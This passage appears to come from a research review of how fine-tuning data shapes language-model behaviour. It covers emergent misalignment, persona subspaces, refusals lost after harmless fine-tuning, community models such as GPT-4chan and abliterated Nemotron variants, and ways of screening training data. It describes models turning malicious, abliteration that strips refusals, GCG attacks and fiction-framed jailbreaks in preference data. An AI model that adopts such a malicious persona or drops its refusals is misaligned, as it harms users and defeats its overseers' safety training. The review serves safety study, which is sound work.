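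The contrast between human and model writing is less clear than the conclusion suggests. At the lower learning rate, the two kinds of data caused about the same amount of misalignment. At the higher rate, human-written documents made many more answers incoherent than model-written ones did, and the test never counts an incoherent answer as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 7 percent were misaligned for human text and 12 percent for model text. For Gemma 2 9B, the order is reversed, with about 9 percent for human text and 7 percent for model text.

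This human text seems mainly to have damaged the models' ability to answer questions. The experiment can't show whether the text would also make a model malicious if the model stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it wouldn't, since natural human errors hardly activated the toxic persona feature. But most of their human data was technical or factual, and neither team tested raw, hostile forum threads.

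### Whether the personas exist before fine-tuning

Models seem to learn to represent characters very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that usable persona vectors formed within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors for simple traits that are common in the training text formed first.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is the most direct test of whether fine-tuning uses such existing structure. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from how the prompt described the speaker.

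For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace, a small set of directions. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random subspaces would. Most of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

During fine-tuning on harmful advice, Nadaf removed the part of the activations that lay in the subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, the operation is

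$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The misalignment rate fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent. Adding a random vector had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning worked through something already in the model. It is less certain what Nadaf removed. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the removal may have destroyed its ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the model must also have contributed by then. All the measurements come from one model that had already been through assistant training, which may have shaped the subspace.

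### Fine-tuning as an update over characters

Marks and colleagues offer a general account of these results. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character. Assistant training makes one kind of character, a helpful assistant, the most probable speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* treats each further training example as evidence about who that speaker is. For a persona $c$ and training pairs of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

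$$P(c \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

The prior $P(c)$ is the persona's probability before fine-tuning. The likelihood, the product on the right, is the probability that this persona would have given all the training answers. The posterior, the persona's probability after fine-tuning, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1 across all personas.

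Suppose a model can play only three characters, and the training answers are correct but full of swearing. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Prior | Chance of a crude, correct answer | After one example | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite assistant | 98% | 1% | 55.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Rude but honest expert | 1.5% | 50% | 42.1% | 96.2% | 99.7% |
| Malicious adviser | 0.5% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

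The malicious adviser's probability rises at first because it swears more than the polite assistant. But it rarely gives correct advice, so the rude expert soon fits the data much better. This resembles the profanity experiments, where the model became rude but gave only a few clearly malicious answers.

Polite but harmful advice would have the opposite effect. If the three characters gave such answers 0.5, 1 and 50 percent of the time, the probability of the malicious adviser would reach 98 percent after two examples. The account also explains why training on insecure code did little harm when the prompts requested the code for a class. A helpful assistant would also provide the code in that case, so providing it is no longer evidence of malice.

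Fine-tuning on random mistakes should lead a model to act like a careless or poorly informed character rather than a malicious one. If the mistakes are mixed with good answers, the model should act like someone who is usually right. This fits the finding that the toxic persona feature responds weakly to natural human errors.

Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Three examples wouldn't change a real model this much. With thousands of examples, the formula would put nearly all the probability on one character, but real misaligned models give mostly normal answers to many questions. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the account doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. The account also takes the set of characters as given, whereas Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning can damage the model's ability to play them.

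Marks and colleagues also mention a possible bias in the evidence. Current methods could be overlooking features that fine-tuning creates, because these may be harder to interpret than features that survive from pretraining.

### Rival explanations

Fine-tuning may instead remove inhibitions without selecting a bad character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a repeat of the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model proposed making kindness mandatory when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned model's answers to questions about religion and similar topics much more likely to be written by a human than its own answers. The post suggests that the training broke the controls on a text predictor, which went back to writing like people online.

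Such a model might be crude and erratic without being malicious. But the post compares it only with the original GPT-4o. A commenter asked for the same test on models trained on secure and educational code. If those models sound equally human, a loss of inhibition can't explain why only insecure code caused broad misalignment.

Wang and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this explanation, in which models become misaligned because they lose their refusals. They repeated their bad-advice experiments on a GPT-4o model that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary model did.

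Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusal, empathy and identity as an assistant. Strengthening one assistant-identity feature in Llama 3.1 8B cut its misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. Models may lose the assistant character and gain a harmful one as part of the same change.

Another explanation is that models represent "normal" and "aligned" behaviour in overlapping ways. An assistant's usual answers are nearly always both, so training it to behave abnormally could also make it less aligned. This would explain why odd but harmless data can cause misalignment.

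It also predicts that stranger data will do more harm, but Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors in otherwise ordinary advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly bad advice. Nadaf's subspace overlapped with the model's direction for assistant-like behaviour, but removing only the part unrelated to that direction still prevented misalignment. Overlap is therefore unlikely to be the main cause when the training data is harmful, though it could be when the data is merely odd.

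The persona and overlap accounts make similar predictions about odd data. A commenter on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* argued that models have seen so much chatbot text that a strange answer is strong evidence of a different speaker. Training on equally improbable answers from a kind eccentric and a hostile one would distinguish the two accounts. The overlap account predicts similar misalignment from both, while the persona account predicts much more from the hostile one.

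Broad misalignment may also be easier to learn than a narrow bad habit. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that different harmful datasets pushed models in the same general direction. To get models to misbehave only on the training topic, the researchers had to add a penalty for other changes in behaviour. The general solution, misbehaving across topics, was more stable and efficient. This is compatible with the persona account, since the general solution may be easy because the model is adopting a character it already knows.

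Some of the change may be unrelated to the model's persona. Nadaf measured how far the first training update would push Qwen towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed it about 7 percent further than the same code with an educational purpose, but harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 updates, the models trained on educational code were, if anything, slightly more misaligned than those trained on insecure code. The persona account explains the small difference at the first update, but not the much larger push that all the datasets shared.

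### Losing refusals without losing detection

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then act on that recognition. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that harmless fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing even though it still recognises the harm. They studied models that take spoken requests, in which an audio encoder converts sound into activations for a language model. They fine-tuned only the language model, on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that Kimi-Audio answered harmfully rose from 4.6 to 87.1 percent.

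In two other models, the researchers calculated a refusal direction, which is the mean activation for requests that the original model refused minus the mean for those it answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, the activations' average position along this direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 after fine-tuning on a quarter of the data, and to 8 after three-quarters. The rate of harmful answers rose from 7.7 to 20.2 and then 32.1 percent. After training on written transcripts of the same quarter of the data, the average position stayed near its original value and the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1 percent.

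The evidence that refusal weakened is good for Audio Flamingo 3 but poor for Qwen2.5-Omni, where the refusal direction depends on the single request that the original model had answered. For both models, the evidence that detection survived is indirect. Roh and colleagues infer it from the unchanged audio encoder, which guarantees only that the language model receives the same input. They didn't test whether the language model's later layers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

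A system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers on AdvBench from between 24 and 66 percent to below 1 percent. This is better evidence that the models could still recognise harm. But the test used only harmful requests, so the models might have been refusing almost everything.

Roh and colleagues believe that fine-tuning damages both steps in text models. Zhang and colleagues' work on Llama 3 suggests otherwise, because that model could still recognise harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning.

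## Evidence from released models

The evidence so far comes from models researchers trained for experiments. Hobbyists and companies have also published models trained on forum posts, chat logs and other models' output. A released model can show that an effect is possible, but it rarely shows what caused it. Outsiders can usually compare the model with its starting model, but not with a version trained the same way on clean data. Developers also tend to change several things at once and publish the version they like best.

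### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. He had fine-tuned it on 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common there, and the model learned to write similar ones. In the model card, *gpt-4chan*, Kilcher warned that offensive output was very likely and recommended strict limits on any deployment.

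He had also let bots that used the model post on /pol/ without telling the board's users. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10 percent of all posts on the board. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, first restricted downloads and then disabled them. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022), and several had posted copies elsewhere.

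GPT-4chan shows that a text predictor trained on a hateful forum will imitate it convincingly, which is unsurprising. It provides little evidence about how such training affects refusals, because its base model, GPT-J, had no safety training to lose. A more informative result is that the bots often published empty posts, which helped users identify them. Real users often post a picture with no text, and the training data contained only the text, so the model had learned that a post can be blank.

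### Why its truthfulness score rose

Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. In his video he said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model".

In the multiple-choice version, the model must pick the one true answer from four or five options. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, one of the benchmark's creators pointed out that random guessing scores 0.226. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, which is lower by about one answer out of 817 questions.

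GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than chance because they had learned the misconceptions from human text and tended to choose them. Kurenkov suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-J forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. If a model starts with a score of $s$ and fine-tuning makes it guess on a share $\lambda$ of the questions, its expected new score is roughly

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + 0.226\,\lambda$$

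A model that scored 0.200 would rise to 0.213 if it guessed on half the questions, without learning anything true. Kurenkov adds that fine-tuning on random strings would have raised the score even more.

GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false statement, so an irrelevant reply can pass. The automatic judge was a version of GPT-3, and forum posts may have been too unlike the answers it was trained to rate for its ratings to be reliable.

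A later model trained on the same collection of posts had the opposite result to GPT-4chan. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 7B on more than 2 million /pol/ threads, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. frzr-labs used a different scoring method, so only the direction of the change is comparable with GPT-4chan's. It attributes the drop to conspiracy theories and satire in the posts. If Qwen started out better than chance, more guessing could also explain the drop.

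Yotsuba also scored lower on nine of the ten other tests of general ability, maths and science. The largest of these drops was on a maths test, from 36.3 to 27.8. Some of the drop in truthfulness may therefore reflect a general loss of ability, which continued pretraining on any raw text might have caused. The developers suspect that missing pictures made the model less coherent, because many threads make no sense without them. They kept those threads to avoid shrinking the dataset and report no version trained without them.

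### The Assistant_Pepe models

A pseudonymous developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, has claimed that 4chan data can make an assistant more capable. The developer released several Assistant_Pepe models in 2026, all meant to be helpful while joking and insulting people as a forum user would. According to AI-Radar's summary of the developer's account, the 8-billion-parameter version beat Nvidia's Nemotron model after training on an extended 4chan dataset, and its "political alignment" also changed. The summary gives no scores for either claim.

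Nemotron is also the wrong baseline. The hosting company's page, Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), lists the starting model as an "abliterated" version of Nemotron. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it can no longer easily represent the refusal direction in its activations, which removes most refusals without any new training text. If a test marks refusals as wrong answers, abliteration can raise the score before any training on 4chan posts. A fair comparison would use the abliterated model as the baseline, but neither account gives its score.

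The model card for the 70-billion-parameter version, *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), cites results from UGI, a leaderboard that rewards models for answering without censorship. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of whether 4chan data improved the model's abilities. On the leaderboard's separate intelligence score, the model apparently got 35.3, compared with 30.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 31.4 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This is better evidence of a gain, but it doesn't show that 4chan posts caused it. Other training examples, or fine-tuning in general, could have had the same effect.

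The developer was most impressed by two trick questions. One asks how a man without limbs washes his hands, and the other whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The 70B model got both right on the first try, although the answers weren't in its training data. But the developer had trained several competing versions and released this one partly because it showed this kind of lateral thinking. Suppose each of five versions had a one-in-five chance of answering both questions correctly. The chance that at least one would succeed is

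$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A 32B model trained on the same data never got both right, so the data alone evidently isn't enough to produce the ability.

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the 4chan text in any of these models, which would require matched controls trained on ordinary forum text. Yotsuba, which allows the cleaner before-and-after comparison, mostly got worse. But its developers trained it on raw threads to imitate the board, so its decline doesn't rule out a benefit from a data mixture designed for training an assistant.

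Other 4chan models come with even less evidence. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray describes 8B and 24B models trained on boards other than /pol/ and calls the posts coherent, but gives no test scores. *GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat* was trained on the same posts plus filtered chat data. In a sample answer on its model card, the model is asked to continue a joke number sequence, but it quotes the request line by line in 4chan's format and then keeps repeating the same few questions. This is a clear example of a model carrying a forum's format into a conversation, though one answer can't show how often that happens.

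### Truth Terminal

Chat logs between language models can be as odd as forum posts. In 2024, the researcher Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a model that posted on X. It became famous when its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token. Its training text came from Infinite Backrooms, a website where Ayrey stored automated conversations between two models. Pirate Wires' *Slop World* reports that his prompts steered one model toward themes like consciousness, while the other simulated a computer.

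*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on LessWrong, reports that Andy Ayrey fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 500 of the most bizarre conversations. He added a paper about religions invented by AI, which he had written with help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Its case study was a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme. The introduction to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* also describes a Llama 70B model fine-tuned on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. Neither account gives the training settings.

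Ayrey selected the data for strangeness from about 9,000 conversations, so it wasn't unfiltered in the usual sense, and the model's strange writing about memes and religion is unsurprising. Its public posts are a poor sample of its behaviour, because Ayrey had the log-ins for its X account and the Daily Dot reported doubts about how autonomously it operated. No one appears to have compared its refusals or coherence with those of the original Llama model, so the case mainly shows that a few hundred conversations can give a large model a memorable character.

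### Toxicity in Gemma, Llama and Phi models

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested 28 models more systematically. They fine-tuned six small assistants from Google, Meta and Microsoft with LoRA for one pass over Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. They also tested two popular community versions of each assistant from Hugging Face and, where available, the base model without assistant training.

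Each model responded to 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 highly toxic prompts from the same collection, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. The researchers took the most probable answer, up to 50 tokens long, and counted it as toxic if a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. The classifier detects only abuse of particular groups.

The table gives the percentage of toxic answers.

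| Model | Base | Assistant | After Dolly | More toxic community version | Less toxic community version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 (uncensored) | 6.0 (Guanaco) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 (Chinese) | 4.0 (German) |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 6.7 (Orca) | 2.4 (customer support) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 (abliterated) | 0.4 (EZO) |
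| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 (Moxoff) | 3.9 (Alpaca-style) |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 (Italian) | 3.6 (Japanese) |

Assistant training had reduced toxicity in all four models with a published base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it in five of the six assistants, by at least 2.5 points each. Gemma 2B's toxicity rose most, especially on the highly toxic prompts, where it went from 1.5 to 14.6 percent. The exception was Llama-2, whose toxicity fell by 0.1 points according to the paper's text and 0.5 according to its tables. Either drop would be too small to count as a real change.

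Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the increases. One is that the assistants forgot their safety training, which should have moved each back towards its base model's rate. The other is that they learned from Dolly, which should have moved them all towards a similar rate. The results fit the second explanation better. The assistants' rates ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 percent before training on Dolly and from 5.8 to 8.8 percent afterwards. Gemma 2B had the least toxic base model but ended up the most toxic, well above its base rate. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text, so a stronger tendency to answer may be the cause. The evidence is at most suggestive because it comes from only four base models and one dataset.

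Eight of the twelve community versions were more toxic overall than the assistants they came from. The other four were less toxic, but by at most 0.3 percentage points, or about seven answers out of 2,400, so they are better described as unchanged overall. The highly toxic prompts provide stronger evidence of change in both directions. On those prompts, the German version of Llama 3.1 was less toxic than the original assistant (5.7 against 7.2 percent), and the Chinese version was more toxic (10.2 percent). Both differences were credible in the researchers' statistical analysis.

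An overall rate can also hide changes that cancel out. The Guanaco version of Llama-2 scored 6.0 percent overall, close to the assistant's 6.3 percent. Its toxic answers fell from 44 to 13 on the 400 prompts about race, gender, age and religion, but rose from 78 to 105 on the 1,000 highly toxic prompts.

A user couldn't have predicted these results from the models' descriptions. The uncensored version of Llama-2 was much more toxic than the original, but the abliterated version of Gemma 2 was hardly more toxic than its original. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used different datasets. The method could also matter, because abliteration usually removes refusals without training the model on offensive text, so the model won't necessarily write insults.

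None of the twelve community models came with safety test results, although people had downloaded them more than 60,000 times in the previous month. Their developers also gave too little information about data and training settings to build a matched control. The Dolly models can serve as a rough substitute, since they show how much toxicity harmless data can add. Only the uncensored Llama-2 and Moxoff's Phi-3 were clearly more toxic than the Dolly version of the same assistant. The other ten models' scores give no reason to suspect toxic training data.

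### Habits that developers traced to their own data

Developers can examine training data and earlier model versions that outsiders never see, so they are better placed to find the cause of an odd habit. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, mostly in harmless metaphors. The habit grew stronger in later models.

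OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy during reinforcement learning had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task.

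The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the model's answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

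The evidence for the reward's role is strong, because OpenAI could compare the scores the reward gave to different answers to the same task. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain, since OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the creature words. The company has since removed the reward and filtered these words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. A check for harmful or false examples would have missed the problem, because each goblin metaphor was harmless and only their frequency was odd.

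A much smaller project produced a similar habit. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to avoid common chatbot phrases by imitating selected answers from a "teacher" version of the model. After two rounds, the model joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original. It also invented studies and wrote opinion pieces that expressed no opinion.

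Kannike traced the joined sentences to an instruction in the teacher's prompt to connect sentences with words such as "which" and "so". The second round used only 171 answers, and all had passed a filter for known writing tics, but the filter didn't cover this one. For a third round, Kannike rewrote the prompt and rejected answers with too many of these joins. The rate of ", which" fell from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words. Kannike changed the prompt and the filter together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but it supports the view that the habit came from the training answers.

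## Tests of screening data before training

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the training data only after several models had picked it up. Developers can look for such problems earlier by screening the data, which means scoring every training example, dropping the worst ones and training on the rest. A fair test of screening compares it with deleting the same number of examples at random, because a smaller dataset may do less damage whatever it contains. The test should also check that the model still learns its task.

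### Keyword filters, safety classifiers and LLM ratings

A keyword filter works for problems that someone can name in advance, such as mentions of goblins. It can't pick out the lists and maths answers that weakened Llama-2's refusals, because they contain no suspicious words. Safety classifiers judge the whole example. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for instance, estimates the probability that a prompt and its answer are unsafe.

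Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by risk, using Llama Guard and two methods that use a model's activations, LARF and their own DataShield. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 safest examples in each ranking. The table shows the percentage of DirectHarm4 requests that the resulting models answered harmfully. The rate was 12.8 percent before fine-tuning and about 37 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from either dataset.

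| Ranking method | Alpaca, riskiest | Alpaca, safest | Dolly, riskiest | Dolly, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 82.5 | 66.8 |
| LARF | 50.5 | 1.3 | 81.5 | 9.5 |
| DataShield | 63.8 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 2.0 |

Llama Guard found dangerous Dolly examples about as well as LARF did, although the paper describes safety classifiers as unable to detect this kind of data. However, the Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest did much more damage than randomly chosen ones, so a low risk rating doesn't show that an example is safe to train on.

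An LLM judge can follow a more detailed rubric. *Follow the Gradient* used Qwen3 8B to rate the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset, from 0 (safe for all audiences) to 5 (highly unsafe). The researchers removed the worst-rated share and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the rest, with three runs per setting. They tested the models with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models answered unsafely under attack, and includes results for a gradient filter that the same team developed.

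| Share of data removed | LLM judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Removing 20 percent of the data with the judge worked no better than removing 20 percent at random, which gave 40.0. The researchers suggest that the judge had begun to remove harmless-looking data that supports safety. A simpler explanation is that too few examples scored above 0 to make up the 20 percent, so the rest were picked from those that scored 0. The researchers broke ties at random, and at this setting the judge removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of each of seven very different subsets, including maths, code and tables. This would happen if nearly everything in those subsets scored 0 and only about 5 percent of Tulu 3 scored higher. Roughly three-quarters of the removed examples would then have been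 chosen at random.

### Scores from a model's activations

DataShield builds on Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more likely to comply. DataShield starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. At every layer, it computes a compliance direction as for a persona vector, by subtracting the mean activation for refusals from the mean for harmful answers.

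They then choose the layer where the distance between the two groups of answers along the compliance direction is largest relative to the variation within each group. This was the 14th layer in both Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5 7B.

Finally, they score each training example by how much more compliant its answer is than the one the model would have given itself:

$$s = \left(h_{\text{training answer}} - h_{\text{model's own answer}}\right) \cdot v$$

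Here $h$ is the average activation at the chosen layer and $v$ is the compliance direction, scaled to length 1. Generating an answer for every prompt would take too much computing, so they replace the second term with the activation at the prompt's last token. Across seven datasets, the average of this simplified score correlated above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of compliance. But the answers in those datasets were clear acceptances or refusals, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the score ranks ordinary helpful answers.

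LARF (layer-aware representation filtering) finds the layers that matter for safety by scaling their activations and checking how the model's responses change. It then compares each training example's activations at those layers with those of reference examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested removal by taking 10,000 random examples from each dataset, deleting the riskiest 20 percent and training models on the remaining 8,000. The table again gives the percentage of DirectHarm4 requests that the models answered harmfully.

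| Model and dataset | Original model | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 26.8 |

Filtering improved safety in every case, but only Llama 3 on Alpaca came close to its original safety, and it had lost the least. After training on filtered Dolly, the same model still answered 60 percent of requests harmfully. The ranking seems good, since fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked safest made Llama 3 safer than it was before. But much of the risk in Dolly lies outside the worst-ranked fifth, so a developer who wanted to keep the model's original safety would probably have to discard most of the dataset.

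This test has no comparison with random deletion, so some of the improvement may come from training on fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues also report only safety scores for the filtered models, which is a serious omission because DataShield tends to remove open-ended questions with long answers and keep classification and extraction tasks. A model trained on what remains may be safer partly because it has learned different skills.

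DataShield ranked 10,000 examples in half an hour on one GPU. The gradient method of He and colleagues took 3.5 hours, and a method that trains a separate ranking model took 40 hours on two GPUs.

To screen for traits such as sycophancy, developers can use the same calculation with a persona vector in place of the compliance direction. The researchers who introduced persona vectors tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million real chatbot conversations. Training on the highest-scoring conversations shifted models further towards the trait than training on random ones did. The score can therefore rank real conversations, but removing a trait by deleting the highest-scoring ones is harder.

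### Scores from gradients

Another approach uses gradients, as He and colleagues did to search for damaging examples. A full gradient contains one number for every weight, so storing one for each example in a large dataset is impractical. SimpleLoRIF, the method in *Follow the Gradient*, shrinks gradients in several steps.

The team ran each Tulu 3 example through a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and computed gradients only in its last four blocks of layers. For each weight matrix in those blocks, they used fixed random projections to reduce the gradient to a 32 by 32 table. They then approximated the table as the product of one column $u$ and one row $v$, so that 64 numbers replaced 1,024. The similarity of examples $a$ and $b$ is a sum over the weight matrices $\ell$:

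$$s(a,b) = \sum_\ell \left(u_\ell^a \cdot u_\ell^b\right)\left(v_\ell^a \cdot v_\ell^b\right)$$

If $s$ is high, training on $a$ should also make the answer in $b$ more likely. The team grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF into clusters, compared every Tulu 3 example with each cluster, and kept the score for the closest one. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of examples and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. The table gives GCG attack success rates for four models, averaged over three runs.

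| Model | No filter | Random removal | LLM judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

This is better evidence than the DataShield test because it includes repeated runs, a comparison with random removal, and tests of ability, most of which showed little change. The improvement is modest, though. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, and the largest drop is about 11 percentage points. SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

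The comparison with the LLM judge also overstates how much better the gradient filter is if most of the judge's deletions were random. When each filter removed only 5 or 10 percent of the data, their results differed by less than the normal variation between runs. The gradient filter's advantage seems to be that it can keep finding examples worth removing after the judge can find no more.

Some of its removals look odd. It removed about 40 percent of two subsets meant to teach safety, including a plain refusal of a request for illegal pornography, perhaps because these examples share topics with the unsafe answers. It also tended to remove greetings, simple coding tasks and maths solutions in which a Python tool had crashed. The team suggests that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but nobody has tested this by removing only those examples and retraining a model.

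SimpleLoRIF did worse at predicting emergent misalignment. The team tested whether the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' study had gradients closer to those of misaligned answers than matched secure code did. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.865 in a Mistral model already misaligned by training on the insecure code, but 0.431 in the same model before that training. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, it was 0.604 after training and 0.552 before.

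The method may therefore help trace misalignment after it appears, but on this evidence it wouldn't have flagged the data beforehand. Even the 0.865 may partly reflect familiarity, because the misaligned model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones.

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, further reduce the computing resources required by using only the gradient of the output layer. For each token, this gradient equals the model's prediction error multiplied by its final internal state, and both are available without the backward pass that gradients normally need. This makes their method, RISE, practical to run on Olmo 3 32B.

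In one test, researchers ranked 50,000 posts from the brain rot study, 90 percent of them junk, by their similarity to text based on the control posts. Of the top 5,000 posts, 87.6 percent were control posts, compared with 63.8 percent for a keyword search and 10.3 percent for random selection.

This task may have been easier than it sounds. The brain rot study's first definition makes every control post longer than every junk post, so if the pool followed that definition, a length limit alone would have separated the two perfectly.

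Training on the selected posts also helped little. Pythia-1B, a small open model, scored 2.1 percent on RULER's common-words task before training and 4.1 percent afterwards. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 26.6 percent after training, close to chance, while the same model trained on randomly selected posts scored 28.3 percent.

### An audit of preference data

Preference datasets need a different kind of check, because models learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. *Predictive Data Debugging*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in June 2026, audits two widely used preference datasets. It mostly examines Dolci, the roughly 260,000 answer pairs behind the Olmo models, and uses Tulu 3's preference data for Llama 3 70B. Before DPO training, Goodfire passed the pairs through a model and recorded which internal concepts distinguished the chosen answers. Predictions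 based on these concepts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the model later learned (an R² of 0.9).

The audit found that DPO on either dataset improved general performance but made models more willing to answer some harmful requests. Goodfire traced this partly to preference pairs containing jailbreaks presented as fiction, where the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. DPO on these pairs directly trains the model to comply. Correcting for them kept most of the performance gain without the loss of safety.

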